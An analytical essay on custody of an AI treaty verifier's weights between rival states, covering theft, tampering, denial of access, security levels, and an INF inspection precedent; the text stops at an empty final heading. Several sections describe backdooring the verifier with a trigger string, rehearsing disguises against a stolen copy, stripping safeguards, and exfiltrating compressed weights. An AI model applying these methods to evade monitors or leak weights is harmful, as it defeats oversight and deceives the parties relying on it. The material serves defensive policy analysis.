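# Who should hold the weights of an AI verifier shared by rival states

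## What a shared verifier is and what its custody must protect

A shared verifier is an AI model that rival states agree to use to judge whether each is keeping an agreement. Each state would give the model information it will not show the other, such as its data centres' operating records, and the model would return a short finding on whether that state is within the agreed limits. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of such a verifier in operation, and no full proposal for who would look after one.

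An AI model is a file of numbers stored on particular machines in a particular country, so somebody would have to hold it. The custodian, meaning whoever physically holds the file or the machines that run it, may be able to copy the model, alter it, or keep it from one of the states that rely on it (the parties). This matters because states that need a verifier generally don't trust each other enough to accept those risks.

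### What the custodian holds

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. This process, called inference, reads the weights without changing them, so the same model answers every question.

Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the model, measures the error in the answer, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Training a large model from scratch can take months on thousands of chips, but a short extra round of training on a modest set of examples can change how a finished model behaves on chosen subjects. The altered file has the same size and general look as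 the original, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in a little over 13 minutes.

Copying a verifier's weights leaves the original file intact, so an inspector cannot detect a theft by checking what remains, as they could by weighing a store of plutonium. The copying itself is also hard to notice, because a computer reads the whole file every time it loads the model. A machine can log who reads the file, but the person who runs the machine usually controls the log.

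Encryption and hashing both help, within limits. Encryption makes a file unreadable without a key, a secret number that is typically only 32 bytes long, so custodians can guard something that fits on a slip of paper instead of a terabyte of data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Two states that each recorded the hash of the agreed model could later check whether a given file is that model, but they could not use the hash to find out how many other copies exist.

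### Secrets in, a narrow verdict out

The most developed account of the role is *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. It starts from an old puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without either disclosing their wealth. Cryptographers solved it decades ago with multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's secret inputs. But these protocols need more resources as the calculation grows, and they work only if the parties can write their question as an exact calculation. The parties can do this for "Who has the larger number?" but not for "Do these records, taken together, look like a hidden training run?"

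For these looser questions, the paper proposes a Trusted Capable Model Environment, a closed system in which a model replaces the trusted go-between. Before anything runs, the two sides agree on the model, its prompt (the written instruction it receives), and what may go in and come out. In the example closest to a treaty, a regulator suspects a company of storing customers' data insecurely, and the company does not want its business secrets to leak. They hardcode the agreed model and prompt into the system. The model gets access to the company's code and database, and the system lets out only "YES" or "NO". Both sides receive a notice if the answer is "YES". A shared verifier is the same arrangement with a state in the company's place and its treaty partner in the regulator's.

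Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements. First, the model must be stateless, retaining nothing from the data it handles, so that no secret survives into the next session. Second, information flow must be explicitly controlled, with fixed routes for data to enter and leave, and users must be able to check that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and able to do the job to a standard that all sides accept. They say that current technology meets each requirement only in part. To show what full compliance might look like, they imagine a model built directly into a chip. The parties compare an X-ray image of the chip with its blueprints, enclose the chip in a cage that blocks radio signals, wipe its memory between uses by cutting the power, and allow it to reply only with a number from 1 to 10.

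A human inspector who has walked through a weapons laboratory remembers it, and the host has to rely on that person's discretion from then on. A stateless model is attractive because it keeps no memory of what it inspects. The paper's claim that the host then relies on the system's design and no longer on anybody's honesty slightly overstates the gain, because somebody still has to build and run the system. A narrow output also protects secrets only if somebody limits the questions. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. Protecting secrets therefore also requires an agreed prompt and a cap on how often anyone may use the model.

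The verdict itself is also open to doubt. MPC comes with mathematical proofs, but the paper calls the guarantees here "heuristic", because nobody can prove that a model has correctly answered a question posed in ordinary language. In the paper's own small test, Gemini-1.5-Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024, checked a thousand proposed colourings of random networks, in which no two linked points may share a colour. When the model approved a colouring it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the correct colourings. An inspector with that record would accuse most honest states of cheating. The model is now long out of date, and it did better when allowed to write a program to do the checking, so the results are weak evidence of what a verifier built today could do. They do show why the parties would have to test the model hard before relying on it, and why each would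 then want to be sure that the tested model is the one still running.

The paper discusses custody only briefly and acknowledges that there is "no established standard" for who runs such an environment. It suggests a neutral host that every participant trusts, bound by agreements on data handling, access and dispute resolution. A footnote adds that the trusted party might receive limited authority to decide which queries to run. That authority is sensible when the parties are a company and its regulator, since both can turn to a court, but it is nearly the whole problem when they are hostile states, because a host that may decline a query can shield a violator.

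If the parties published the verifier's weights, there would be nothing to steal. Shumailov and colleagues see an advantage in publishing, because a system built on today's sealed hardware can prove exactly what it is running only to outsiders who know the model and the code. They also point out that anyone who holds the weights can search at leisure, on private machines, for inputs that fool the model. A state planning to cheat would have every reason to do so. Publishing the weights would therefore make the verifier easier to check but also easier to deceive, and custody matters only if the parties choose secrecy or at least want to keep that option.

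### Requiring everyone's consent

Older work on the problem focuses on control. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) asks whether two or more parties could train a model together so that each must consent to every training step and every use. Its concern is as much commercial as political, because a model that took months to train is worth stealing. In its running example, Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the remaining layers, so neither can get an answer alone. How well such a split protects the model is a separate technical question. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) discusses shared governance as one of several tools for AI oversight, meaning that training or inference can go ahead only if all parties agree. It urges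 designers to treat auditing, outside scrutiny and similar aims as one system of information flows, since the same software may serve several of them and a gap in one can undo the rest.

Requiring every party to agree to every use of a model suits joint owners. If two laboratories pool their money to build one, neither should be able to take it, and it can sit unused while they settle a dispute. The states that share a verifier are also the ones it inspects, so although the same rule would make theft and tampering hard, it would also let a suspected state easily and lawfully block its own investigation. The states could instead agree to a fixed schedule of checks when they sign, but some person or machine would still have to carry out the schedule after a state changed its mind, and the parties would again have to decide who holds that machine.

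In a more ambitious version of the idea, AI systems would help enforce settlements between great powers as well as judge compliance. Two states may both prefer a deal to an arms race, yet neither can disarm first because nothing stops the other from breaking its word afterwards. They lack an enforcer that can receive secrets safely, detect cheating and punish it. Speculation about such systems has included joint custody of weights as one way for rivals to gain confidence in each other's systems, but has not specified who would hold what. A verifier that only reports its findings to human officials would require much less of the parties, but they would still have to decide who holds its weights.

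### How far governments have got

Official diplomacy between the United States and China, the two states most likely to need such an arrangement for AI, has so far produced a dialogue and a plan for a hotline. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's Ministry of Commerce called the exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

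Five days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely except in the name, where the American one has "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and the Chinese one has "AI". Both mention exchanging views on risks and benefits and include a promise of another exchange in or by November.

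According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. This is probably the part of the agenda closest to a shared verifier, since two states that meant to rely on one model would first have to agree on how to test it. It is still far from one, because comparing methods commits neither side to accept the other's results, let alone those of a shared verifier.

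Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains that agreement. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such an understanding would not obviously rule out a verifier that reports its findings to officials, but it would be hard to reconcile with one whose findings automatically trigger a military response. Public reporting does not make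 clear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session.

None of these announcements mentions a model that both states would rely on, and the surrounding politics do not suggest that one is coming. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the September results may already be near the most that the relationship can bear. It also cites Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says the incident channel will last only if the two sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it. That would be harder with a verifier, which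 would routinely handle far more sensitive material.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by Chinese and Western authors. It considers how the two countries could turn broad aims for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. The abstract describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, with mechanisms that vary in maturity. The abstract does not list a jointly held model among them, but the study calls for research on verification tools that both countries would trust, and a shared verifier would be such a tool.

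### Three threats and four powers

Custody of the weights can fail through theft, unilateral modification or denial of access. Theft means obtaining a usable copy without the agreed consent. An encrypted copy is of little use to a thief without the key. Unilateral modification means changing the weights without the agreed consent, from light retraining to replacing the whole file. Denial of access means preventing another party from using the verifier, whether by open refusal, a power cut, a destroyed disk or a delay that lasts until the answer no longer matters.

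A verdict can be unreliable even when the weights are secure. A custodian can make a sound model useless by rewriting its prompt, which is why Shumailov and colleagues want users to be able to check the prompt and the limits along with the model. A state can also submit false records, and no custody arrangement can prevent that.

How much harm a custodian can do depends on which of four separate powers it has: to store the weights, run them, change them or export them. Suppose States A and B have agreed that neither will train an AI model using more than a fixed amount of computing. Every three months each submits its data-centre logs, and the verifier classifies each state as "within the limit" or "over the limit". A national laboratory in State A holds the only copy of the verifier.

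In the first case, the laboratory can only store the encrypted file, and the key is held elsewhere. A's officials cannot read the weights or usefully alter them. But storage alone lets them deny B access to the verifier, because they can wipe the disks and report a fire in a quarter when they expect a bad verdict.

If the laboratory also runs the model, it can deny B access without destroying the weights. It can put B's request at the back of the queue, or announce maintenance for the week in which B most wants an answer. This kind of denial is easy and reversible, and so more tempting. A can also privately run draft versions of its own logs through the verifier until one passes, then submit that version. This isn't theft as defined above, since no copy of the weights has left the laboratory, but it gives A some of the advantage that stealing them would.

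Someone must be able to update the verifier's weights, because chips and training methods will change and a fixed verifier will become outdated. But whoever can update the weights can also retrain the model on doctored examples until it answers "within the limit" whenever a log contains some innocuous-looking string. If A made this unilateral modification, it could then put the string in its own logs. B could submit records for years without noticing, because the model would assess B's records just as before.

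Export, the power to send a copy of the weights off the agreed machines, also has a legitimate use, because a careful laboratory keeps a backup at a second site. But the same power lets A's intelligence service receive a copy that B never agreed to, which is theft even if the laboratory had the right to hold the original.

A treaty can grant these powers separately, but an ordinary computer does not keep them apart. To run a model, the computer must hold the weights in readable form in its memory, and an administrator who controls the machine can copy or overwrite that memory. In practice, permission to run the model therefore includes the ability to export and change the weights, unless special hardware or a cryptographic method prevents it. Encryption alone separates only the power to store the weights from the other powers, and only while the file is not in use.

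State B might ask for a second copy on its own soil. A could then no longer deny B the verifier, but B's officials would be able to copy and alter the model, as A can now. B could also detect some abuses by A more easily than others. It would notice a refusal at once. It could catch an altered model if it had kept the hash and had a trustworthy way to compute a new one from the weights actually running on A's machines. It would have no comparable way to detect a copy made by A's laboratory.

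## What a thief gains from the verifier's weights

State B has two reasons to worry about a copy it cannot detect. First, a model that can recognise hidden weapons work or a cyber operation may also be able to help a thief carry one out, which is why criminals and outside governments would want it. Second, State A could use a private copy to test ways of hiding a violation until the copy returned a clean verdict. Such testing mainly helps a state that the verifier inspects.

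### Capability without the refusals

A model that can spot a covert cyber operation in a data centre's records must contain information about what such operations look like, and the same information would help someone plan one. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can undo it with further training. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as a reason to guard weights closely, noting that access to them "allows removal of most safeguards".

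A thief who has the weights needs little else to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US research organisation, lists only two other requirements: computers to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers fit together), which a thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 750 words or so, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, one of the leading models of the time.

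Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, show what an unguarded model can be used for. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. The committees cite an American developer's report that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, can build complete cyber exploits (working attack programs) on its own. The developer judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committees, removing the Zhipu model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used an attack tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese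 developer.

How much a thief would gain from a verifier's weights depends on what models the thief already has. The United States and China both have strong models, so a stolen verifier would add to their capabilities only where it was better than those. A smaller state or a criminal group could gain much more. The states most likely to sign such a treaty would probably benefit more from being able to rehearse against the verifier than from any capability it added.

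### Rehearsing the inspection

An adversarial input is designed to make a model answer wrongly. A stolen copy of the verifier's weights would let a cheat search for such inputs in private, just as published weights would.

Suppose the parties test their verifier on a large set of staged violations and it misses 2% of them. A state that hides a training run and submits its records once then has about a 2% chance of getting away with it. With a stolen copy of the weights, the state can test many disguises privately and submit only one that has already passed. If each disguise has an independent 2% chance of passing, the state has an 87% chance of finding one that works within 100 tries, and a 98% chance within 200. The other party would see a clean verdict from a model with a known miss rate of 2% and would have no particular reason to doubt it, even though the tests measured that rate on disguises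 chosen without access to the model.

A real search might go faster than this, because the holder of the weights can also see how close each draft came to passing. A private copy also lacks the log and the agreed cap that might reveal or limit a custodian's trial runs on the official copy. If each rival were given its own copy, both could test drafts this way without stealing anything.

The evidence for this danger comes from earlier, general research on adversarial inputs, which Shumailov and colleagues cite. They did not test the danger on an inspection task, so nobody knows how many drafts a state would have to try before one fooled a real verifier. Rehearsal works only if the private copy gets the same input as the official one. The parties could therefore give the verifier some evidence that the inspected state cannot edit or predict, such as satellite images, or records that the other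 side picks at random after the state has submitted its files. RAND lists a related defence for ordinary models, in which the operator adds a secret passage before each user's question. The passage could not stay secret permanently if both parties must check the verifier's prompt, but a machine could draw a new one at random when each check begins.

### Five levels of security

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* has become the usual reference for judging how well a developer guards its weights. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and military takeover. It also describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one below it and includes the measures of all lower levels.

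| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access logs, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
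| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

A verifier shared by great powers would need SL5, because the agencies that SL5 is meant to stop would make stealing it a priority. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts RAND consulted agreed on what the lowest two levels required but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some believed that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

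The scale also leaves out some of the risks to a verifier. RAND mostly assumed that the thief would be a foreign state working in secret, and warned that weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power at home. If A's national laboratory holds the verifier, B has most to fear from A's own services, which may be able to enter openly. RAND also set aside tampering and loss of access, so a custodian could reach SL5 and still alter the model or refuse to run it.

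The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, chip suppliers and national security officials, that is writing a standard and a technical roadmap for the fifth level, SL5. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a US national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. His proposal covers malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

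Laboratories have committed to less. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving that protection. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own. According to an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks in April 2026 to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Neither company's standard would be enough to protect a verifier that a major power wanted to steal.

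Anthropic's recommendation also rests on the assumption that members of a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights, so it calls for defences against the strongest actors outside the regime. That assumption would not hold for a shared verifier, because the states inside the agreement are the most likely to steal its weights.

### What a slow connection buys

A model's size helps its defenders because a larger file takes longer to steal. Stealing a terabyte of weights over a network would take at least 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, a speed found inside data centres. At 1 megabit a second, slower than most home connections, it would take about 93 days. Anthropic limits the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights so that a theft would take long enough for somebody to notice.

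But thieves can shrink the file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen model does not have to run well at first, because the thief can repair it with some extra training. They compressed a small open model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and after the repair its accuracy on a standard exam was only 1.6% lower than the original's. At 1.15 bits per weight, a verifier with a trillion weights would shrink from 1 terabyte to about 144 gigabytes.

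| Speed of the connection | Full file | Compressed file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days |
| 1 kilobit a second | 254 years | 36 years |

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. The second group's concern is reasonable for commercial services, which must send out vast amounts of text and images every day, but a verifier has much less to send. Even at 1 kilobit a second, it could return a full page of reasons in under half a minute, while sending out the compressed weights would take decades. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress much further, perhaps to a tenth of a bit per weight, though they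 inferred this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test how well such a model would perform. Even with that much compression, the theft would take about three years.

A thief could also hide the weights inside the model's normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes having a second, trusted server rerun the model's answers and flag any that the model was unlikely to have given. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic to use undetected. The paper estimates that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a busy commercial server would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. It adds that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth having by the end.

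The later paper *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) offers a version of the check that operators can consult after every answer without accumulating false alarms. In its tests, some very slow leaks still went undetected for 250 answers. Leaks that slow would delay the theft of a whole model but could let a small secret through. For a verifier, the most important small secret is the decryption key, which is 32 bytes and would cross even the 1-kilobit connection in about a quarter of a second. The limit would therefore barely slow a thief who already had the encrypted copy.

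The results of a rehearsal are small too. A technician at the custodian's site who finds that the verifier ignores a certain kind of record can carry that fact out in memory and leave the weights where they are. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to technical know-how for a similar reason, since some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Output limits protect the capability in the weights much better than they protect knowledge of how to fool the verifier.

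They also don't stop someone who can remove the disks. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has broken in over the network and cannot plug in a drive. A custodian can plug one in, and so can any government able to send people into the building.

### Learning from the answers alone

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights. One way is distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The imitation is usually much weaker than the original, as Brown and colleagues note, but making it requires only the access an ordinary customer has.

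Distillation has become a grievance between the United States and China, the two states most likely to need a verifier. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from, to collect answers from leading American models and reproduce their abilities. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on this practice, and add that American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese models. These claims come from one rival's legislators about the other's companies, and some of the evidence is classified. Whether or not the charge is true, American negotiators would probably bring the suspicion to any talks about a verifier built from an American model.

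A verifier that answers only "within the limit" or "over the limit" gives an imitator very little to learn from. If two states each submit logs every three months, it gives eight one-bit answers a year. An explanation with each verdict would reveal much more, but the parties would have good reason to want one, because an unexplained accusation is hard to act on or contest. They might settle for explanations only with "over the limit" verdicts, which should be rare.

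Someone who can query the verifier without limit is in a much better position. A custodian could run a hundred thousand invented logs through it, record the verdicts and train a substitute to predict them. The substitute would be useless for cyber operations, but it would be good enough for rehearsal if it made the same mistakes as the original. The cap on queries therefore has to apply to the custodian as well as the parties, and someone other than the custodian has to be able to check that it is followed.

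### Making the prize smaller

Since no custodian can yet promise SL5, the parties might prefer a verifier that is less worth stealing, such as a narrower model, an older one, or one whose weights are already public.

Removing dangerous abilities from a general model would be the simplest way to narrow it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this ideal but write that it has "remained elusive technically" and might damage too many legitimate uses. The parties could instead train a small model on little except data-centre logs, so that it never learned to write attack programs. Such a model might be enough for a treaty with one measurable limit, like the cap on computing that A and B agreed, but it would struggle with the looser questions that make an AI verifier attractive. A small model is also quicker to steal. One with a billion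 weights fills about a gigabyte, which a thief could send out over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The thief would gain little capability but would still have an exact copy to rehearse on.

An older model is less worth stealing once open models can do the same things. According to the committees, Zhipu's open model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after about five months, and they no longer assume that Chinese models trail the American frontier by six months in cybersecurity. If five months is typical, a connection limit that delays a thief by a year protects most of the capability's value, while one that delays the thief by 13 days protects very little. But an older model may also be worse at verification, especially if the state it inspects uses newer models to plan the concealment.

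A thief can practice against an exact copy of the official verifier for as long as that verifier remains in use, even if far better models have become free to download. The parties could shorten that period by retraining the verifier regularly, but each update would give someone a chance to tamper with it.

If the parties chose a public model, a thief would gain no capability by stealing its weights. The custodian would then only have to stop anyone from modifying the weights or blocking access to them. But both parties, and anyone helping them, could freely practice deceiving the verifier without breaking any rule. Outside researchers could also look for weaknesses and report them for the parties to fix, though a state that meant to cheat would not disclose the ones it found.

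The parties could also start from a public model, retrain it together on examples of violations, and keep the retrained weights secret. Stealing those weights would give a thief little new capability, and a state that wanted to cheat without them would have to practise its disguises on the public model. Secrecy would protect less the more often disguises that fool the public model also fool the retrained one. The parties could measure how often this happens before they sign.

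## Custody by one party or by the model's developer

The simplest arrangement leaves the weights with whoever built the model. A state, or a company under its law, keeps the verifier on its own machines, and the other state sends its records and gets back a verdict. Commercial AI services already work this way, so the arrangement needs no new technology. It also gives one side control over storing, running, changing and exporting the weights.

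### A query from submission to verdict

Suppose a company in State A runs the verifier and State B sends in its quarterly data-centre logs. B encrypts the logs in transit, so nobody can read them by intercepting them. But the company's server has to decrypt them before the model can process them, and then the company's staff can read them too. Even if the model retains nothing, the server can keep a copy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to study attempts to get around the safeguards.

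Whoever runs the server chooses which model answers. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension in 2026, it announced that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to another of its models, Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026). A custodian could make a similar switch secretly, for B's requests alone, and B could not tell from a one-word verdict which model had produced it.

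Finally, the server sends the verdict to B. A single line of code could change "within the limit" to "over the limit" before the verdict is sent. A digital signature would prove that the reply came from the company's server, but not that the model had written it. Checking the weights by hash would not reveal the change either, because the weights would be unaltered. The custodian can also delay the process at any stage, though B would notice that.

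When one state, A, holds the weights, its rival, B, has little reason to trust a verdict that A is complying or that B is not, because A has an interest in clearing itself and perhaps in accusing B. B could believe a verdict against A, since A would have no motive to fake one, but a dishonest A would never send it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, through their developer, Anthropic. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group.

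The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June, required it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It complied, but said publicly that the flaw was narrow and that other available models could do the same things.

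The order would have let US citizens and lawful residents keep using the models. But Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A script that Willison (2026) was using to query Fable 5 about once a minute lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

By 27 June the Commerce Department had allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but had kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Most customers had been without the models for about 19 days. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to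 ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

The letter's legal basis was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it covered foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay questions whether answering a query is an export, since the user never receives the weights and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had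 not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

These doubts mostly concern queries. The essay accepts that giving a foreigner the weights themselves would probably count as releasing technology. A government would therefore have a stronger legal case for stopping an agreed transfer of a verifier's weights than it had in June.

If the verifier had run on either model, the order would have cut off the other state's officials, even though nobody had aimed it at them. Nineteen days is about a fifth of a quarter, long enough to include a scheduled check. A treaty could grant a licence in advance, which would prevent accidental cut-offs. A deliberate cut-off would then be an open breach, but A could still commit it.

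The episode is evidence only of denial of access. There is no sign that the government asked for a copy of the weights or ordered Anthropic to retrain them. Still, the service behaved differently on some tasks when it came back, so a state relying on it would have had to repeat its tests before trusting it again.

A private company is a slightly better custodian than a government laboratory because it may object in public. Anthropic did so the same evening, so a treaty partner would at least have known what had happened. But a company can also refuse service on its own initiative. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations majority-owned by entities in China and other countries it considers adversarial. If the developer held the weights, B would depend on the goodwill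 of both the company and its government.

### An American X-ray machine at a Soviet missile plant

Rival states have relied on each other's equipment before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in 1988, banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Each country could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, and American inspectors to Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25.

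The SS-25 was essentially a variation of the SS-20 (Los Angeles Times, 1990), and missiles left the plant in canisters inside railcars. To tell the two apart, the Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage.

An X-ray machine could also reveal design secrets. The two governments dealt with that risk in an agreement signed on 21 December 1989, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts as *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. Soviet officials received an inventory ten days before any equipment arrived. They could examine the cargo, study the manuals, and watch the equipment being installed, tested and operated. They could also have any device removed if it could do something unconnected with the inspection.

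The image could show only the second stage's cylinder, 307 centimetres long, and a small margin at each end. Soviet staff could shield the rest of the missile, and they placed radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had fallen. If the image covered too much, the Americans had to erase it and start again while Soviet officials watched. The Americans had to give notice before switching the machine on, and the Soviets could measure the beam with their own instruments. Someone from each side signed both paper copies of every image.

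The agreement nearly broke down within three months. In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to the machine's magnetic-tape storage, its safety procedures and the rules for operating it jointly, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. On 1 March they refused to let a missile railcar go through the scanner. Americans watched the railcar until 9 March, when the Soviets took it out unscanned, and two more left the same day. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant and agreed on technical changes, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

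The Soviet Union probably accepted the machine because its use was limited to one narrow question and the plant could keep making SS-25s. Moscow also had a matching right to install its own imaging machine at Magna after nine months' notice. Until then, the Americans would open up their large missile stages for Soviet inspectors to see and measure.

An AI verifier would be harder to accept on these terms. Soviet engineers could look for hidden functions in CargoScan by reading its manuals and measuring its beam, but nobody can find a hidden behaviour by reading a model's weights. Either government could also re-measure a signed X-ray image, which is impossible with a one-word verdict. CargoScan held little worth stealing, but a host that had a verifier's weights could use the model's capabilities and practise deceiving it.

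### The case for a single custodian

Even so, the weights are easier to protect from theft when one party holds them. A thief has only one site to attack, and the parties can spend their whole security budget on it. Every additional site needs its own guards, isolated network and vetted staff, and the weights are only as safe as the least secure site.

The developer already has the weights. If A's company trained the verifier, moving the official copy to a neutral country would not remove the copies in A. The company could promise to delete them, but nobody could prove that it had. Other arrangements may therefore protect against denial and tampering but not against theft by the original developer. The parties could avoid this only by training the verifier somewhere that neither controlled alone.

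Having one custodian also makes responsibility clearer. If the service stops or the weights leak, B knows which government to confront, though it may not know whether that government stole the weights or was itself robbed. One custodian also costs less, since the parties pay for only one set of machines and one expert staff. It can also repair faults without waiting for several governments to agree.

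### When the other side could accept it

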